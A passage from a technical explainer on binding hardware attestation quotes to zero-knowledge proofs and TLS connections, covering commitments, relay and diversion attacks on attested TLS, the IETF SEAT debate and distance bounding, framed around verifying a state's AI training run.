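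Extraction is also harder to define when the prover has outside help. An extractor recovers the witness by examining the prover, so it may fail if someone else prepared part of the proof. Earlier work showed that knowledge soundness is impossible to guarantee for arbitrary outside information, so *Proposal*, a draft standard by Benarroch, Campanelli and colleagues for proofs about committed data, defines it relative to a specified kind. A's quotes are outside information because they come from a chip that A cannot look into. In the argument above, the analyst simulates the chip and can see D and r. B has to assume that the quotes don't help A defeat the extractor, which seems safe for ordinary signatures.

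### Why soundness alone is not enough

Step 3 fails completely for many commitment schemes if the proof has plain soundness instead of knowledge soundness. Benarroch and colleagues require commitments to be statistically hiding, which means that even an opponent with unlimited computing power learns essentially nothing about the data. This hiding is possible only if the commitment could have come from any data.

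Gopalakrishna's system uses Pedersen commitments, which have this property:

C = vG + rH

Here v is the amount, r is a random number, and G and H are fixed elements of a group. For a small example, let the group be the numbers 0 to 10 with addition modulo 11, and let G = 1 and H = 3. The amount 7 with r = 2 gives 7G + 2H = 13, which is 2 modulo 11. The amount 1 with r = 4 gives 1G + 4H = 13, which is also 2. Each amount has exactly one r that leads to 2. In a real group a second r also exists, but A cannot find it, because that would require knowing which multiple of G the element H is.

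Suppose A uses such commitments in the training example. Whatever x A sends, and for any dataset and starting weights, there are random strings that open c_D, c_0 and c_T to the run of p on that dataset and those weights. The claim that some data, weights and random strings fit x is therefore true for every x, so a proof that is only sound gives B no information about the data A has.

### What the chip has to contribute

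The argument relies on the attested software computing c_D from the data in its own memory and on the attestation key still being secret, and cryptography doesn't guarantee either.

Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) stress in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* that AMD's firmware signs the report data field without interpreting it. If the approved software also offered a general service that puts any 64 bytes into the field, A could use it to get 0d92 signed, and the bound check would pass. A less obvious failure could occur if the software hashes the dataset on disk and later reads the files again for training, because A controls the disk and can swap the files in between. To prevent this, the software has to copy each piece of data into protected memory once, then hash and train on that copy.

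B can establish this only by reading the source code and confirming that it compiles to a program with measurement m. Any change to the software produces a new measurement, so B has to repeat the work after every update. Gopalakrishna lists this as one of the design's unresolved drawbacks. In that system, the team that sets the rules signs both the limit on orders and the measurement of the only program allowed to prove compliance with it, so a compromised AI program cannot change either.

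Where the data come from is a separate question. Allen and colleagues distinguish computational integrity, meaning that the declared program produced the output, from data integrity, meaning that the program fetched its data from the intended source. Gopalakrishna plans to use Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which have no network access of their own, so all data pass through a host that the verifier does not trust. To protect the data, Gopalakrishna proposes an encrypted connection from the data source into the enclave. The measured software must contain the key that identifies the source, and the source must release its access credentials only to attested software. The host can then delay the data but cannot change them. Gopalakrishna has specified this arrangement but not yet measured it.

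State B has no such source, because the training data are A's own files. From the bound check, B learns that the chip trained on D and that the proof is about D, but not that A considers D important. Under the definition by Backes and colleagues, the source signs only one value under each label, so a customer cannot obtain two different readings for the same hour. Attested chips lack this rule, so A can restart the approved software and run it twice with the same nonce, once on D and once on D′, then show B the matching quote and proof for D′. A thus substitutes data by choosing which run to show instead of by changing the proof. To prevent this, B would need to account for everything the chips did, which a binder cannot do.

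If A has extracted the attestation key from a listed chip, it can sign 0d92 itself, and ε_quote becomes 1. B would then have only the proof's guarantee that someone who held D′ ran p on it, or at least computed a proof to that effect. That guarantee still holds, and it is more than B would have from a quote alone.

Poor randomness can endanger keys, as leaks can. Sardar and colleagues note that software inside a confidential VM may generate its own keys from poor randomness, and they cite a flaw in AMD's Zen 5 processors that could make some instructions return insufficiently random values while reporting success. They add that this does not show that the keys that sign attestations are compromised. In the bound check, poor randomness would mainly hurt A. A predictable r would let B test guesses about the data against c_D, but it would not help A open c_D to two different values.

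### Commit, attest, prove

One might want the quote to cover the proof and the proof to cover the quote, so that nobody could exchange either. Taken literally this is impossible. The chip cannot sign a hash of π before π exists, and the prover cannot include a hash of q before q exists. The way out is for the quote to cover the statement instead of the proof:

1. B sends the nonce n.
2. The attested software computes the commitments and thereby the statement x.
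3. The software puts H(tag ‖ n ‖ H(vk) ‖ x) in the report data field, and the chip signs the quote q.
4. The prover computes π for x and, if desired, makes it depend on a hash of q.
5. B checks q, recomputes the hash and verifies π.

In step 4, the prover can use the Fiat–Shamir transform, which most non-interactive proofs already rely on. It replaces the random challenge that the verifier would send in an interactive proof with a hash of everything exchanged so far. If that record includes H(q), a different quote leads to a different challenge, and the prover's answer is no longer valid. Gopalakrishna's prover adds H(q) to the record before it starts the proof. The paper describes the quote as entering the record before the prover generates any commitment, but this cannot apply to C_v, because the quote already contains a hash of it.

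Gopalakrishna considers it necessary that the quote cover the commitment and that the proof cover the quote. The four-step argument needs only the first link to show that the quote and the proof concern the same data. The second link prevents a third party from taking someone's proof and presenting it with another valid quote for the same statement. It also makes the system less tolerant of mismatches between the prover and the verifier. In an early version, the prover always included the quote, but the verifier expected it only when there was a rule about the prover's measurement, so every proof failed when there was no such rule. Only a test of the complete system revealed the error.

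The separation in time is itself useful. Benarroch and colleagues note that people can publish commitments before anyone has decided what to prove about them. B could collect quotes during a training run and choose its questions months later, and A could take as long as it needs to compute the proofs.

A long run may need several quotes. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, the attestation of a result covers a hash of the earlier attestations for the model and the inputs, so changing any input invalidates everything after it. Similarly, A's software could sign c_D and c_0 at the start of training, then sign c_T and a hash of the first quote together at the end.

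### Four constructions

The bound check puts a shared commitment in the report data field. This requires no change to the chip and very little change to the proof system. B sees the whole quote, including the certificates that identify the platform, which B needs for its list of inspected chips. Other proofs can use the same commitment. Benarroch and colleagues describe how two different proof systems can prove separate facts about the same committed data, even if different organisations set them up years apart.

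Alternatively, A can keep the quote q private and prove that it has a valid one. The proved relation then also requires that the manufacturer's key (or a chain of certificates below it) verifies the signature on q, and that the report data field in q matches the data in the witness. B sees only the public inputs, such as the manufacturer's key, the measurement and the nonce. Backes and colleagues call their version of this approach the generic construction. Balan and colleagues describe an early example, PhotoProof, which proves that an edited photograph derives from an original that secure hardware signed.

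This hides the identity of the chip. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes a method for cloud customers who have two attestations of one machine, one from the processor and one from the cloud company's virtual TPM. The TPM's certificates often reveal the machine's region. Instead of showing the certificates, the customer could prove that they belong to an approved provider and that the two attestations are consistent. A could prove to B in the same way that the chip is on the list of inspected chips without revealing which one it is. The proposal has not been implemented, and the main obstacle may be that cloud companies would have to publish the lists.

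The drawback is that the prover must run the signature check inside the proof. Backes and colleagues estimate that this takes at least a thousand multiplications per signature, and roughly ten thousand for some schemes. With 1,000 separately signed inputs, the generic construction took 491 seconds to produce a proof. They therefore designed an authentication tag that the proof system can check with very little computation, which reduced the time to 20 seconds. A chip does not produce such tags, but attested software could create them with its own key and put a hash of the corresponding public key in the report data field. In the public version of the scheme, the proof grows with the number of authenticated values. It was 126 kilobytes for 1,000 values, so it would be about 126 gigabytes for a billion. A single signature on a commitment to the whole dataset avoids this growth.

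In a signature of knowledge, the proof is also a signature on a message the prover chooses. It is valid only for that message, and only someone who holds a witness can produce it. If the message is the session and a hash of the quote, the holder of the witness has vouched for that combination. Used alone, this does not stop input substitution. A holds both D′ and a genuine quote from the run on D, so A can sign that quote with its proof about D′. The construction is useful against outsiders who want to combine pieces from different sessions, but it needs a proof system in which nobody can turn an existing proof into a new one, which ordinary knowledge soundness does not guarantee. *CC* (Kosba, Zhao and colleagues, 2015) applies known techniques for strengthening proof systems so that they remain secure as parts of larger protocols.

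The prover can also run inside the TEE, as in Gopalakrishna's design. The data and the random strings then never leave protected memory, and the same software computes the commitment and proves statements about it. The quote must still cover the public inputs, or A could present the enclave's quote with a proof made elsewhere. Proving takes far more memory and computation than running the program, and B also has to read the proving software. The enclave could simply sign the statement that the order is under the limit, but a proof still limits what an attacker can do after breaking the enclave. The attacker can lie about the amount behind the commitment but cannot prove that a committed 12 million is below 10 million.

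| Construction | Does it stop A's substitution? | What B sees of the quote | Main burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared commitment in the report data field | Yes | Everything | The software must use a commitment that the proof system can handle |
| Quote verified inside the proof | Yes, if the relation also links the report data field to the witness | Only what the public inputs reveal | Signature and hash checks inside the proof |
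| Proof that signs the session and the quote | No, because A can sign a quote about other data | Everything | A proof system that resists alteration of existing proofs |
| Prover inside the TEE | Only if the quote covers the public inputs | Everything | Proving in protected memory, and more code to review |

The shared commitment is the natural starting point for state B because it works with existing chips and lets B see which chip signed, as B wants. A can add a signature of knowledge with little overhead. Verifying the quote inside the proof makes sense if A refuses to reveal which of its machines did the work.

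### Hashes for chips and hashes for proofs

Chips and proof systems work best with different hash functions. Processors compute SHA-256 and SHA-384 quickly, and attestation formats use them throughout. These functions mix individual bits, but most proof systems represent a computation as additions and multiplications modulo a large prime, which makes operations on single bits slow to prove. Backes and colleagues report about 24,000 multiplications for one SHA-1 computation on 416 bits. At that rate, hashing one gigabyte of training data inside the proof would take about 460 billion multiplications, not counting the training. Newer proof systems handle bits better, but proving the hash of a dataset this size still takes a lot of computation.

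The report data field makes it possible to avoid this, because the hardware does not check what the field contains. The attested software can compute c_D with a function that takes little computation to prove, then apply SHA-384 only to the short list containing the tag, the session and the commitments. B recomputes this small hash outside the proof, so the proof contains no SHA computation. Benarroch and colleagues list several candidates for the commitment, including Pedersen commitments and Merkle trees, which hash data in pairs up to a single value. Kosba and colleagues include a library of functions suited to proofs in their system. Such functions are usually slow on ordinary processors, and the software has to run them over the entire dataset. Many are also newer than SHA-2 and have had less scrutiny, which matters because the term ε_open now depends on them.

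Sometimes A has already published a SHA-256 hash of the data, for instance in a record made before anyone planned a proof. The attested software can then read the data once, compute both the old hash and the new commitment, and include them in d. This assures B that both belong to the same data only if B trusts the software and the chip. A stolen attestation key would let A pair any hash with any commitment. If B does not want to depend on the chip, A has to prove the match, which again requires the computationally heavy step of proving SHA-256.

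Commit-and-prove systems can at least confine that overhead. Lipmaa (2014), in *Prover-Efficient Commit-And-Prove Zero-Knowledge SNARKs*, built proofs for different kinds of statement that all reuse the same committed data, whereas earlier efficient schemes had tied the commitment to the statement. *LegoSNARK* (Campanelli, Fiore and Querol, 2019) is the basis for the definitions by Benarroch and colleagues. It shows that many existing proofs, including the widely used Groth16, already contain a commitment to part of the witness, and it explains how to turn these into systems that work with an outside commitment. A could then use one proof system for the hash and another for the training, and both would refer to c_D.

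The commitments must also use the same form of the data. A chip stores a dataset as bytes and the weights as floating-point numbers, while a proof uses whole numbers modulo a prime. Balan and colleagues note that proofs about AI models often start from a converted version of the model, and the user has to trust the conversion. This is manageable for training data, because the software can convert the data first and commit to the converted version. The final weights are harder, because if the chip rounds differently from the proof at any step of training, they produce different weights and different values of c_T, and the bound check rejects an honest A.

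## Formal analysis of attestation inside TLS connections

The bound check works over any connection, because B notices if anyone changes the quote, the proof or the statement on the way, but it covers only those items. If B also wants to send the attested software something confidential, such as a decryption key, or take further answers from it without a new quote each time, B has to make sure that the other end of its encrypted connection is the attested software itself. This is the wrong-connection problem from the first example. Most formal analysis of it concerns Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that encrypts web traffic.

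### The handshake in TLS 1.3

A TLS connection starts with a handshake, in which the client and the server agree on keys and the server proves its identity. In version 1.3, these are the messages that matter for attestation:

1. **ClientHello.** The client sends a random number n_c and a key share g^x, where x is a secret it has just chosen and g is a fixed element of a group.
2. **ServerHello.** The server sends its own random number n_s and its key share g^y.
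3. **Certificate.** The server sends its public key, normally with a signature from a certificate authority that ties the key to the server's name.
4. **CertificateVerify.** The server signs a hash of all the messages so far with the matching private key, its identity key.
5. **Finished.** The server sends a keyed checksum of the messages so far, and the client replies with its own.

The client and the server can both compute g^xy, but an eavesdropper who sees only g^x and g^y cannot. From this shared secret they derive two sets of keys:

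handshake traffic keys = F₁(g^xy, Hash(ClientHello, ServerHello))

application traffic keys = F₂(g^xy, Hash(ClientHello, …, server's Finished))

The handshake keys encrypt messages 3 to 5, and the application keys encrypt the data that follows. After the handshake, both ends can compute an exporter value, a secret number that lets another protocol refer to this connection.

The client cannot tell from the shared secret alone who else holds it. An attacker between the client and server could run a separate handshake with each, using its own key shares. In ordinary TLS this attack fails at message 4, because the attacker cannot sign with the server's identity key.

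### Attesting before, during or after the handshake

Sardar (2026), in *Pre-, Intra- and Post-handshake Attestation*, an IETF draft, sorts the existing protocols by when the attester signs its quote.

In pre-handshake attestation, such as Intel's RA-TLS protocol, the quote exists before the connection starts. RA-TLS puts the quote where the server's certificate would normally go, and the quote covers the server's public key. This requires no changes to TLS, and the server can use one quote for many connections. But the quote may be old, and a timestamp does not help much because a confidential VM often has no clock it can trust.

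In intra-handshake attestation, also called early attestation, the server requests the quote during the handshake and sends it with its certificate. The client then knows the server's software as soon as the connection is ready, but this approach requires changes to TLS libraries and slows the handshake. Markus Rudy of Edgeless Systems, whose product attests during the handshake, ran a quick test for the draft. The median time from the first packet to the arrival of the quote was 140 milliseconds on an AMD machine and 1,020 on an Intel TDX machine. Checking the Intel quote took another 340 milliseconds. An ordinary connection to a neighbouring machine opened in under 2 milliseconds. These are preliminary figures from one laboratory, but they suggest that saving a network round trip, a common argument for early attestation, matters little over short distances.

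In post-handshake attestation, the client and server complete a normal handshake, and the client then requests a quote over the open connection. The client must not send any sensitive data until it has checked the quote. It can repeat the request as often as needed without reconnecting, which suits a training run that lasts for weeks. The application, or a layer between it and TLS, has to manage the exchange.

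The boundaries are not strict. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) describes TLSLatch, which leaves the TLS messages unchanged and attests the server's key share g^y while the handshake continues. Client-side software holds back the client's Finished message and all data until the quote passes verification, and drops them if it fails.

### Diversion and the missing server identity

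Tying the quote to the connection stops a relay, in which the client's connection ends at the attacker, but not a diversion, in which the connection and the quote both belong to the same wrong machine.

*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026), presented at AsiaCCS, examined diversion in RA-TLS and in TLS-a, an IETF proposal for attesting during the handshake. Ordinary TLS aims to authenticate a server with a certified long-term identity. Both attested protocols replaced the certificate with a quote, and their goals became that nobody can alter the quote, that it covers the server's current key and, in TLS-a, that it is fresh. These goals can all be met even if the client does not know whose server it has reached.

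An attacker who controls the network can redirect the connection to any machine that runs the same software in a TEE. An attacker who has also extracted the attestation key of any one machine can sign quotes for a fake environment and read everything the client sends. The IETF draft *RATS Security Considerations* (2026) defines diversion as an attack by someone who controls the network and has access to one such key. Sardar and colleagues conclude that a single compromised TEE could break the security of all attested TLS connections.

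If no key has been extracted, the harm from a diversion depends on where the client is sent. *TEE Anchor* (2026), which proposes that organisations endorse their own machines, treats diversion as a threat only if the client reaches a machine on which physical attacks are feasible. For state B, every machine that A owns meets that condition.

The remedy is to keep ordinary server authentication alongside attestation, as Mihalcea's use-cases draft for the IETF requires. Sardar (2025) distinguishes diversion to a different data centre from diversion within the same one. Server authentication may not prevent the second, because an operator can install the same certificate on all its servers. The client then needs a list of the individual machines it will accept. Participants in the IETF discussion have asked how a client would get a legitimate list of chip identifiers. For B, the inspector's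 list is one answer.

### Three levels of binding and seven binders

Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026) studied relay attacks in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, accepted at the ESORICS conference. The CVE number identifies the flaw in a public register of vulnerabilities. They started from a version of the protocol in which they had already fixed the diversion problem, and analyzed it with ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks.

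The attacker in the model can read, change, drop and insert messages, and can also obtain the server's identity key. Sardar and colleagues list ways the attacker could get this key, including a fault in the program, poor randomness, and a malicious party that supplies the key from outside. In the model, the server attests, only the server authenticates itself, and the client and server share no key beforehand.

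The security goals all have the same form:

ClientX(ev, x) ∧ ServerX(ev, y) → x = y

ClientX(ev, x) records that a client accepted the quote ev on a connection with the key x. ServerX(ev, y) records that a server issued ev on a connection with the key y. The formula requires the two keys to be equal, so a quote from one connection must be useless on any other. The study applies it to three kinds of key:

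| Goal | Key that client and server must share | What the key depends on |
|---|---|---|
| G1 (level 1) | The shared secret g^xy | The two key shares |
| G2 (level 2) | The client's handshake traffic key | The shared secret, ClientHello and ServerHello |
| G3 (level 3) | The client's application traffic key | The shared secret and all messages up to the server's Finished |

G3 implies G2, and G2 implies G1, because each level contains the ingredients of the one above it in the table and, in the model, two keys are equal only if all their ingredients are equal.

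Sardar and his co-authors regard only level 3 as sufficient, because the application key encrypts the client's secrets, while the client's handshake key encrypts only the client's Finished message. Attestation during the handshake cannot reach level 3 directly because the application key depends on a hash of the Certificate message, which carries the quote. The quote would therefore have to contain a value that depends on the quote itself. The same circularity prevented a quote and a proof from covering each other.

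The study tested seven candidates for the binder. In the table, n_a is a separate random number that the client sends for attestation, and pubEK is the public half of the identity key. TLS can compute the early exporter, exp₀, from the ClientHello alone.

| No. | Report data field | What it leaves open | Goals missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | n_c | Both key shares and the server's key | G1, G2, G3 |
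| 2 | n_a | Both key shares and the server's key | G1, G2, G3 |
| 3 | exp₀ | The server's whole answer | At least G3 |
| 4 | pubEK | Both key shares, and freshness | G1, G2, G3 |
| 5 | n_a ‖ exp₀ | The server's whole answer | At least G3 |
| 6 | n_a ‖ pubEK | Both key shares | G1, G2, G3 |
| 7 | n_a ‖ pubEK ‖ exp₀ | The server's key share | At least G3 |

Sardar and colleagues rejected all seven binders and report that attestation during the handshake reaches level 2 at best. For binders 1, 2, 4 and 6, the failure at G1 is easy to see by following the messages.

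### Two relay attacks, message by message

With binder 1, the attested server copies the client's TLS random number into the report data field. The attack does not require any leaked key:

1. The client sends ClientHello with n_c and g^x. The attacker intercepts it.
2. The attacker opens its own connection to a genuine attested server. It sends a ClientHello with the same n_c but with its own key share g^a.
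3. The server replies with its key share g^y and, under the handshake keys, its certificate message with a quote that covers n_c. The attacker shares g^ay with the server, so it can decrypt the quote.
4. The attacker answers the client with another key share of its own, g^b, and a public key of its own, and attaches the quote.
5. The client finds a genuine signature, approved software and its own n_c. It accepts and sends its secrets, encrypted under keys that the attacker knows.

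The client's shared secret is g^xb and the server's is g^ay, so G1 fails and the higher levels fail with it. Step 4 works in protocols where the quote replaces the certificate. If the client also requires a certificate for the server's name, the attacker needs the corresponding private key. Binder 2 is vulnerable to the same attack because the attacker can also forward n_a.

Binder 4 puts the server's public key in the report data field. The attacker in step 4 can then no longer use a key of its own, and without the server's identity key the attack fails at CertificateVerify. Suppose, however, that the identity key has leaked:

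1. The attacker connects to the genuine server as an ordinary client and receives a quote that covers pubEK. It can do this in advance, since the quote contains no fresh value.
2. The client sends ClientHello with n_c and g^x, which the attacker intercepts.
3. The attacker replies with its own key share g^b, then sends pubEK and the quote in the Certificate message.
4. The attacker signs the hash of this connection's messages with the leaked key and completes the handshake.
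5. The client verifies the signature with pubEK, finds the same pubEK in the quote, and accepts.

Binder 6 adds the client's attestation nonce. The attacker must now be connected to the genuine server while the client waits, and must forward the nonce to it. The rest of the attack is unchanged, because nothing in the quote refers to g^x or g^b.

The assumption that this key leaks is contentious. At the March 2026 meeting of the IETF's SEAT working group, recorded in *SEAT Working Group meeting*, Mihalcea asked why the study considers only a leak of this key when another could leak instead. Sardar replied that this was the case in which the attack exists. Others pointed out that a fresh key exchange can keep a connection secure even if a long-term key has leaked.

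*TEE Anchor* calls it robust to put the server's certificate in the report data field, and weak to put only a nonce there. Under its assumptions about the software, the TLS key can leak only through a physical attack. That is less reassuring for B than for a company renting a server from a reputable cloud provider, because State A has physical access to the machine. If A's staff install the key from outside, A also has a copy without needing an attack.

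### Attesting after the handshake with an exporter value

Sardar (2026), in *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation and Proposed Solution in Post-handshake Attestation*, gives a design that puts an exporter value in the quote. It builds on Exported Authenticators, an existing IETF standard that lets either side of an open TLS connection present a further certificate. The client and server first complete a normal handshake with the key pair whose public half is pubEK. The client then sends a request that contains its attestation nonce n_a, and the server computes

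EKM_RD = TLS-Exporter("attestationRD", n_a, L)

rdata = Hash(pubEK ‖ EKM_RD)

ev = Sign(privAK, rdata ‖ dev_state)

L is the length of the output, privAK is the attestation key, and dev_state describes the device, including its measurements. The quote ev now covers the server's handshake key, the client's nonce and a secret value specific to this connection.

The server sends the quote together with a certificate for a second key pair, its long-term key. With the private half, privLTK, it signs a hash that also depends on the connection:

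EKM_HC = TLS-Exporter("attestationHC", n_a, L)

CertificateVerify = Sign(privLTK, c₁ ‖ Hash(EKM_HC ‖ request ‖ certificate message))

The value c₁ is a fixed string. Finally, the server sends a Finished message, a keyed checksum over the same material and the signature. The checksum's key is a third exporter value, EKM_FK, with the label "attestationFK". All three messages therefore depend on the connection, and the signature by the long-term key supplies the server identity that was missing in the diversion study.

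The leaked-key attack now fails. The attacker can still complete a handshake with the client because it holds the leaked identity key, but its connections with the client and the genuine server have different exporter values. The genuine server signs Hash(pubEK ‖ EKM_RD), computed with the exporter value from its own connection, so the client computes a different hash and rejects the quote. The exporter depends on all messages up to the server's Finished, so it reaches level 3.

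*Formal Analysis of Attested TLS* (Sardar, April 2026) reported no known attacks on this kind of protocol. According to the March minutes, Jonathan Hoyland, who had formally analysed Exported Authenticators, pointed out that if a server sends several authenticators over one connection, nothing guarantees that they come from the same device. Each shows that the TLS server shares secrets with some attester, but not necessarily the same one each time. Sardar expected runtime measurements to close this gap, but the ProVerif model treats them as constants.

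This matters for a long training run, in which B collects quotes at intervals over one connection. B would have to compare the platform identity in each quote with its list. To show that the quotes also come from the same running program, the software could link them by hashes, as before, and add a secret that it keeps in memory between quotes.

### The case for a binder made from the hello messages

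In *Using Attestation in Transport Layer Security (TLS) and Datagram Transport Layer Security*, Sheffer, Mihalcea and colleagues (2026) defend attestation during the handshake. They want to implement it entirely within TLS, so that applications need little more than a configuration change and the other side's state is known once the handshake is over. They also expect shared TLS libraries to be more secure than separate code in each application.

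The August 2026 version of their draft defines this binder for a server:

base = HKDF-Expand-Label(0, "attestation base", Hash(ClientHello … ServerHello), L)

binder = HKDF-Expand-Label(base, "attestation", Hash(TLS_Server_Public_Key), L)

TLS derives keys with the function HKDF-Expand-Label. The draft uses it only as a labelled hash, with a string of zero bytes (written 0) in place of the key. The binder is therefore a hash of both hello messages and the server's public key, and anyone who sees the connection can compute the part that covers the hello messages.

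Sheffer and colleagues argue that a binder must be unique to the connection but need not be secret. Both hello messages contain fresh random numbers and key shares, so neither side can determine the hash alone, and no two connections have the same one. They conclude that their binder resists relay as well as an exporter value does. They could not use the ordinary exporter because it exists only after the handshake, and they rejected the early exporter for nearly the same reason their critics do. Without a key agreed in advance, it depends only on the ClientHello, so it contains nothing from the server.

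Their argument holds only if the software generates the identity key inside the TEE and never lets it out. The draft's security "is critically dependent" on how well the key is protected, because the protocol by itself shows only that the TEE has the key.

Sardar and colleagues reply that the binder cannot prevent relay because it contains no shared secret. For their reasons, they cite *Separate but together*, a 2025 conference paper that Sardar wrote with Sheffer, Mihalcea, Deshpande, Fossati and others. The two sides used to work together on this problem. None of the seven binders in the critics' list contains both hello messages, so the results for those seven do not settle whether this binder can prevent relay.

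### What an attacker gains from a leaked identity key

Suppose an attacker controls the network and holds the server's identity key, and the whole TLS stack runs inside the attested environment. The client sends a ClientHello with g^x and expects the quote to contain the binder of Sheffer and colleagues. The attacker can respond in two ways.

An attacker with the leaked signing key can answer the client itself, using its own key share g^b. The attacker and client then share the secret g^xb, and the attacker can sign CertificateVerify with the leaked key. But it also needs a quote that covers the client's ClientHello and the attacker's own ServerHello. If it forwards the ClientHello to the genuine server, the server responds with a new random number and its own share g^y. The quote covers that response instead, so the client would reject it. The attacker also cannot read the quote, because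 the server encrypts it under keys derived from g^xy.

Alternatively, the attacker can forward the server's answer unchanged. The quote then matches, but the client and the server share g^xy, which the attacker cannot compute. The attacker can forward their encrypted messages but cannot read or alter them.

The leaked key, which was enough to defeat binders 4 and 6, is not enough here. The hello messages are public, but they contain both key shares, which determine the shared secret. If the client and the server have the same quote, they have the same hello messages and therefore the same shared secret and handshake keys, which satisfies G1 and G2. Those keys protect the remaining handshake messages, so an attacker without the shared secret cannot change them, and the application keys agree as well. The application keys could differ only if the attacker knew x or y, in which case it could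 read the traffic without changing anything, whether or not the quote contained an exporter value. This argument was made by hand, not proved in ProVerif, and Sheffer and colleagues say that their design still needs formal validation.

The argument changes if the attacker can choose what the attested environment signs. According to the draft, TLS typically runs outside the TEE, where a compromised host can submit a binder and receive a valid quote. As a safeguard, the TEE checks that the binder covers the TEE's own public key. An attacker with the leaked identity key passes this check because it presents the same public key. It answers the client with g^b, computes the binder for this connection, has the TEE sign the binder, and signs the handshake with the leaked key, so the client accepts the connection.

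Including an exporter value in the quote does not help here. The attacker is one end of the client's connection, so it knows the value and can submit it for signing. Keeping the value secret protects only against parties outside the connection.

| What the attacker has | Binder from both hello messages | Exporter value in the quote |
|---|---|---|
| Control of the network | Relay fails | Relay fails |
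| Also the identity key, with TLS inside the TEE | Relay fails | Relay fails |
| Also the ability to have chosen values signed | Relay succeeds | Relay succeeds, unless a second key stops it |
| The server's secret y | Attacker reads the traffic | Attacker reads the traffic |

The second key is the long-term key in Sardar's design, which signs the connection separately. If that key sits in a secure chip that the attacker cannot use, a leaked handshake key is not enough for the attack. This advantage comes from the extra signature, which early attestation could in principle require too. The extra signature would protect B only if A, who operates the machine, could not use the chip to sign.

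On these traces, Sheffer and colleagues are right that the two binders resist relay equally well, and the absence of a secret does not determine whether a binder resists relay. It matters more that the measured software itself generates the key share, runs the handshake and computes the binder. B has to confirm this by reading the source code, just as it has to confirm that the software hashes the data it trains on.

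The critics have better arguments on other points. A quote from the handshake describes the server at one moment, and TLS has no standard way for a server to authenticate itself again later. Sheffer and colleagues have not settled how to renew the quote, though reconnecting is one of their options. A server that attests during the handshake also reveals details of its hardware and firmware before it knows who the client is, which A might well dislike. Sheffer and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that a trusted verifier could issue a signed result that shows only selected details. Sardar argues that anyone who needs repeated attestation has to implement the post-handshake form anyway, so the early form adds complexity without a benefit. This argument is strong for a training run that lasts weeks.

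### What a symbolic proof can show

ProVerif works in the symbolic model. *Misbinding Raw Public Keys to Identities in TLS* (2024), which also uses ProVerif, on another TLS variant, explains that such models treat signatures and encryption as abstract functions and assume they are secure. The attacker can take messages apart and reassemble them, but can decrypt only with the right key. The method finds logical flaws in the order and content of messages.

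When ProVerif finds an attack, it produces a sequence of messages that is easy to check by hand. According to Sardar and colleagues, several IETF participants have reproduced their results, some with formal models of their own. But an attack is only as realistic as the powers the model gives the attacker, which is why the leaked key caused so much argument.

When the tool finds no attack, that result covers only the goals and situations in the model. The diversion study did not find the relay attacks, even though one of its protocols was open to them, because its goals concerned the server's identity. The relay study makes no claims about connections that start from a key agreed in advance, or about clients that authenticate themselves. The goals also need to be chosen carefully. Sardar (2025) compared his goals with a standard scale of authentication properties, one of which requires the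 server to agree on who the client is. A server cannot do this if clients stay anonymous, as they usually do in TLS.

Different groups can also mean different things by "relay". *PRA-TLS* (2026) uses Tamarin, a similar tool, to analyse a protocol that attests the client application using a TPM. Its goal against relay is to tie the host's identity to the code on that host, whereas the ESORICS study ties the quote to a connection's keys. Proving one goal does not prove the other.

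A symbolic proof also gives no probabilities, so the sum of failure probabilities in the bound check needs a computational proof. Such a proof treats the attacker as a program with limited running time and bounds its chance of success. At the March meeting of the Crypto Forum Research Group, which advises the IETF, Sardar asked the cryptographers whether his design needed a computational proof and suggested CryptoVerif, a tool for such proofs. Neither kind of proof covers the program code, so a server that implements a proven protocol can still fail to compare the report data field or leak its key through an unrelated fault.

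### Where the SEAT working group stands

The IETF set up the Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (SEAT) working group to write a standard for attested TLS. Its charter, on the IETF page *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)*, restricts the group to TLS 1.3 and the related protocol DTLS. The group may define extensions and use exporters, but it may not add, remove or change any TLS messages or change how TLS derives keys. It must also seek formal analysis while it writes the specification. According to Sardar, no earlier IETF working group's charter had this requirement.

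At the March 2026 meeting, Sheffer asked the group to adopt the early-attestation draft. Sardar objected that it still changed how keys are derived and so fell outside the charter. Sheffer's side has since described the binder as entirely separate from TLS key derivation. The chairs postponed the decision because they wanted the group to adopt a use-case document first and then compare the proposals against it. Few participants were ready to decide in any case, since a show of hands found that 7 had read the latest version of Sheffer's draft and 19 had not.

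The group has since adopted the use-cases document, and a new version appeared on 15 September 2026. The IETF lists it as the group's only working group document. The competing protocols are still individual proposals, including the early-attestation draft, last updated on 20 September, and the post-handshake draft by Sardar, Reddy and others, updated a day earlier. Reddy is an author of both. The group has not yet chosen between the competing protocols, which it must do to reach the charter's other milestone, a standard for the protocol itself.

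## Laboratory tests of chip proximity and of key extraction

Whichever binder state B chooses, the chip that signs the quote must be in the declared data centre, and its attestation key must never have left the chip. Researchers have tested the first condition by timing chips' replies and the second by attacking servers in the laboratory.

### From a delay to a distance

No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives a time t after the challenge comes from a distance d of at most

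d ≤ ct/2

where c is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres per second. Methods that use this limit are a form of distance bounding. *Association-based Privacy Attacks in Wireless Protocols* (2026) credits the idea to Brands and Chaum, who proposed it in 1994 against relay attacks, which also threaten contactless payment cards and wireless car keys.

For the TPMs that Parno knew, the limit is useless. A reply after half a second could have come from 75,000 kilometres away, and no two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 kilometres apart. The verifier can subtract the time t₀ that the chip needs to compute its answer:

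d ≤ c(t − t₀)/2

This holds only if no attacker can compute the answer in less than t₀. The computing time also has to be steady, because a 1 percent variation in a half-second signature corresponds to 750 kilometres.

Suppose instead that a device plugged into a server exchanges short messages with an enclave, and that each exchange takes 100 microseconds and varies by 1 microsecond. These figures are illustrative. The enclave can then be at most 15 kilometres from the device, however fast it computes. If the verifier can rely on the usual computing time, the remaining uncertainty in the distance is 150 metres.

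To get short and steady replies, distance-bounding protocols do the slow cryptography before the clock starts. A standard example by Hancke and Kuhn works as follows:

1. The verifier and the prover share a secret key. From this key and fresh random numbers, each computes the same two strings of n bits.
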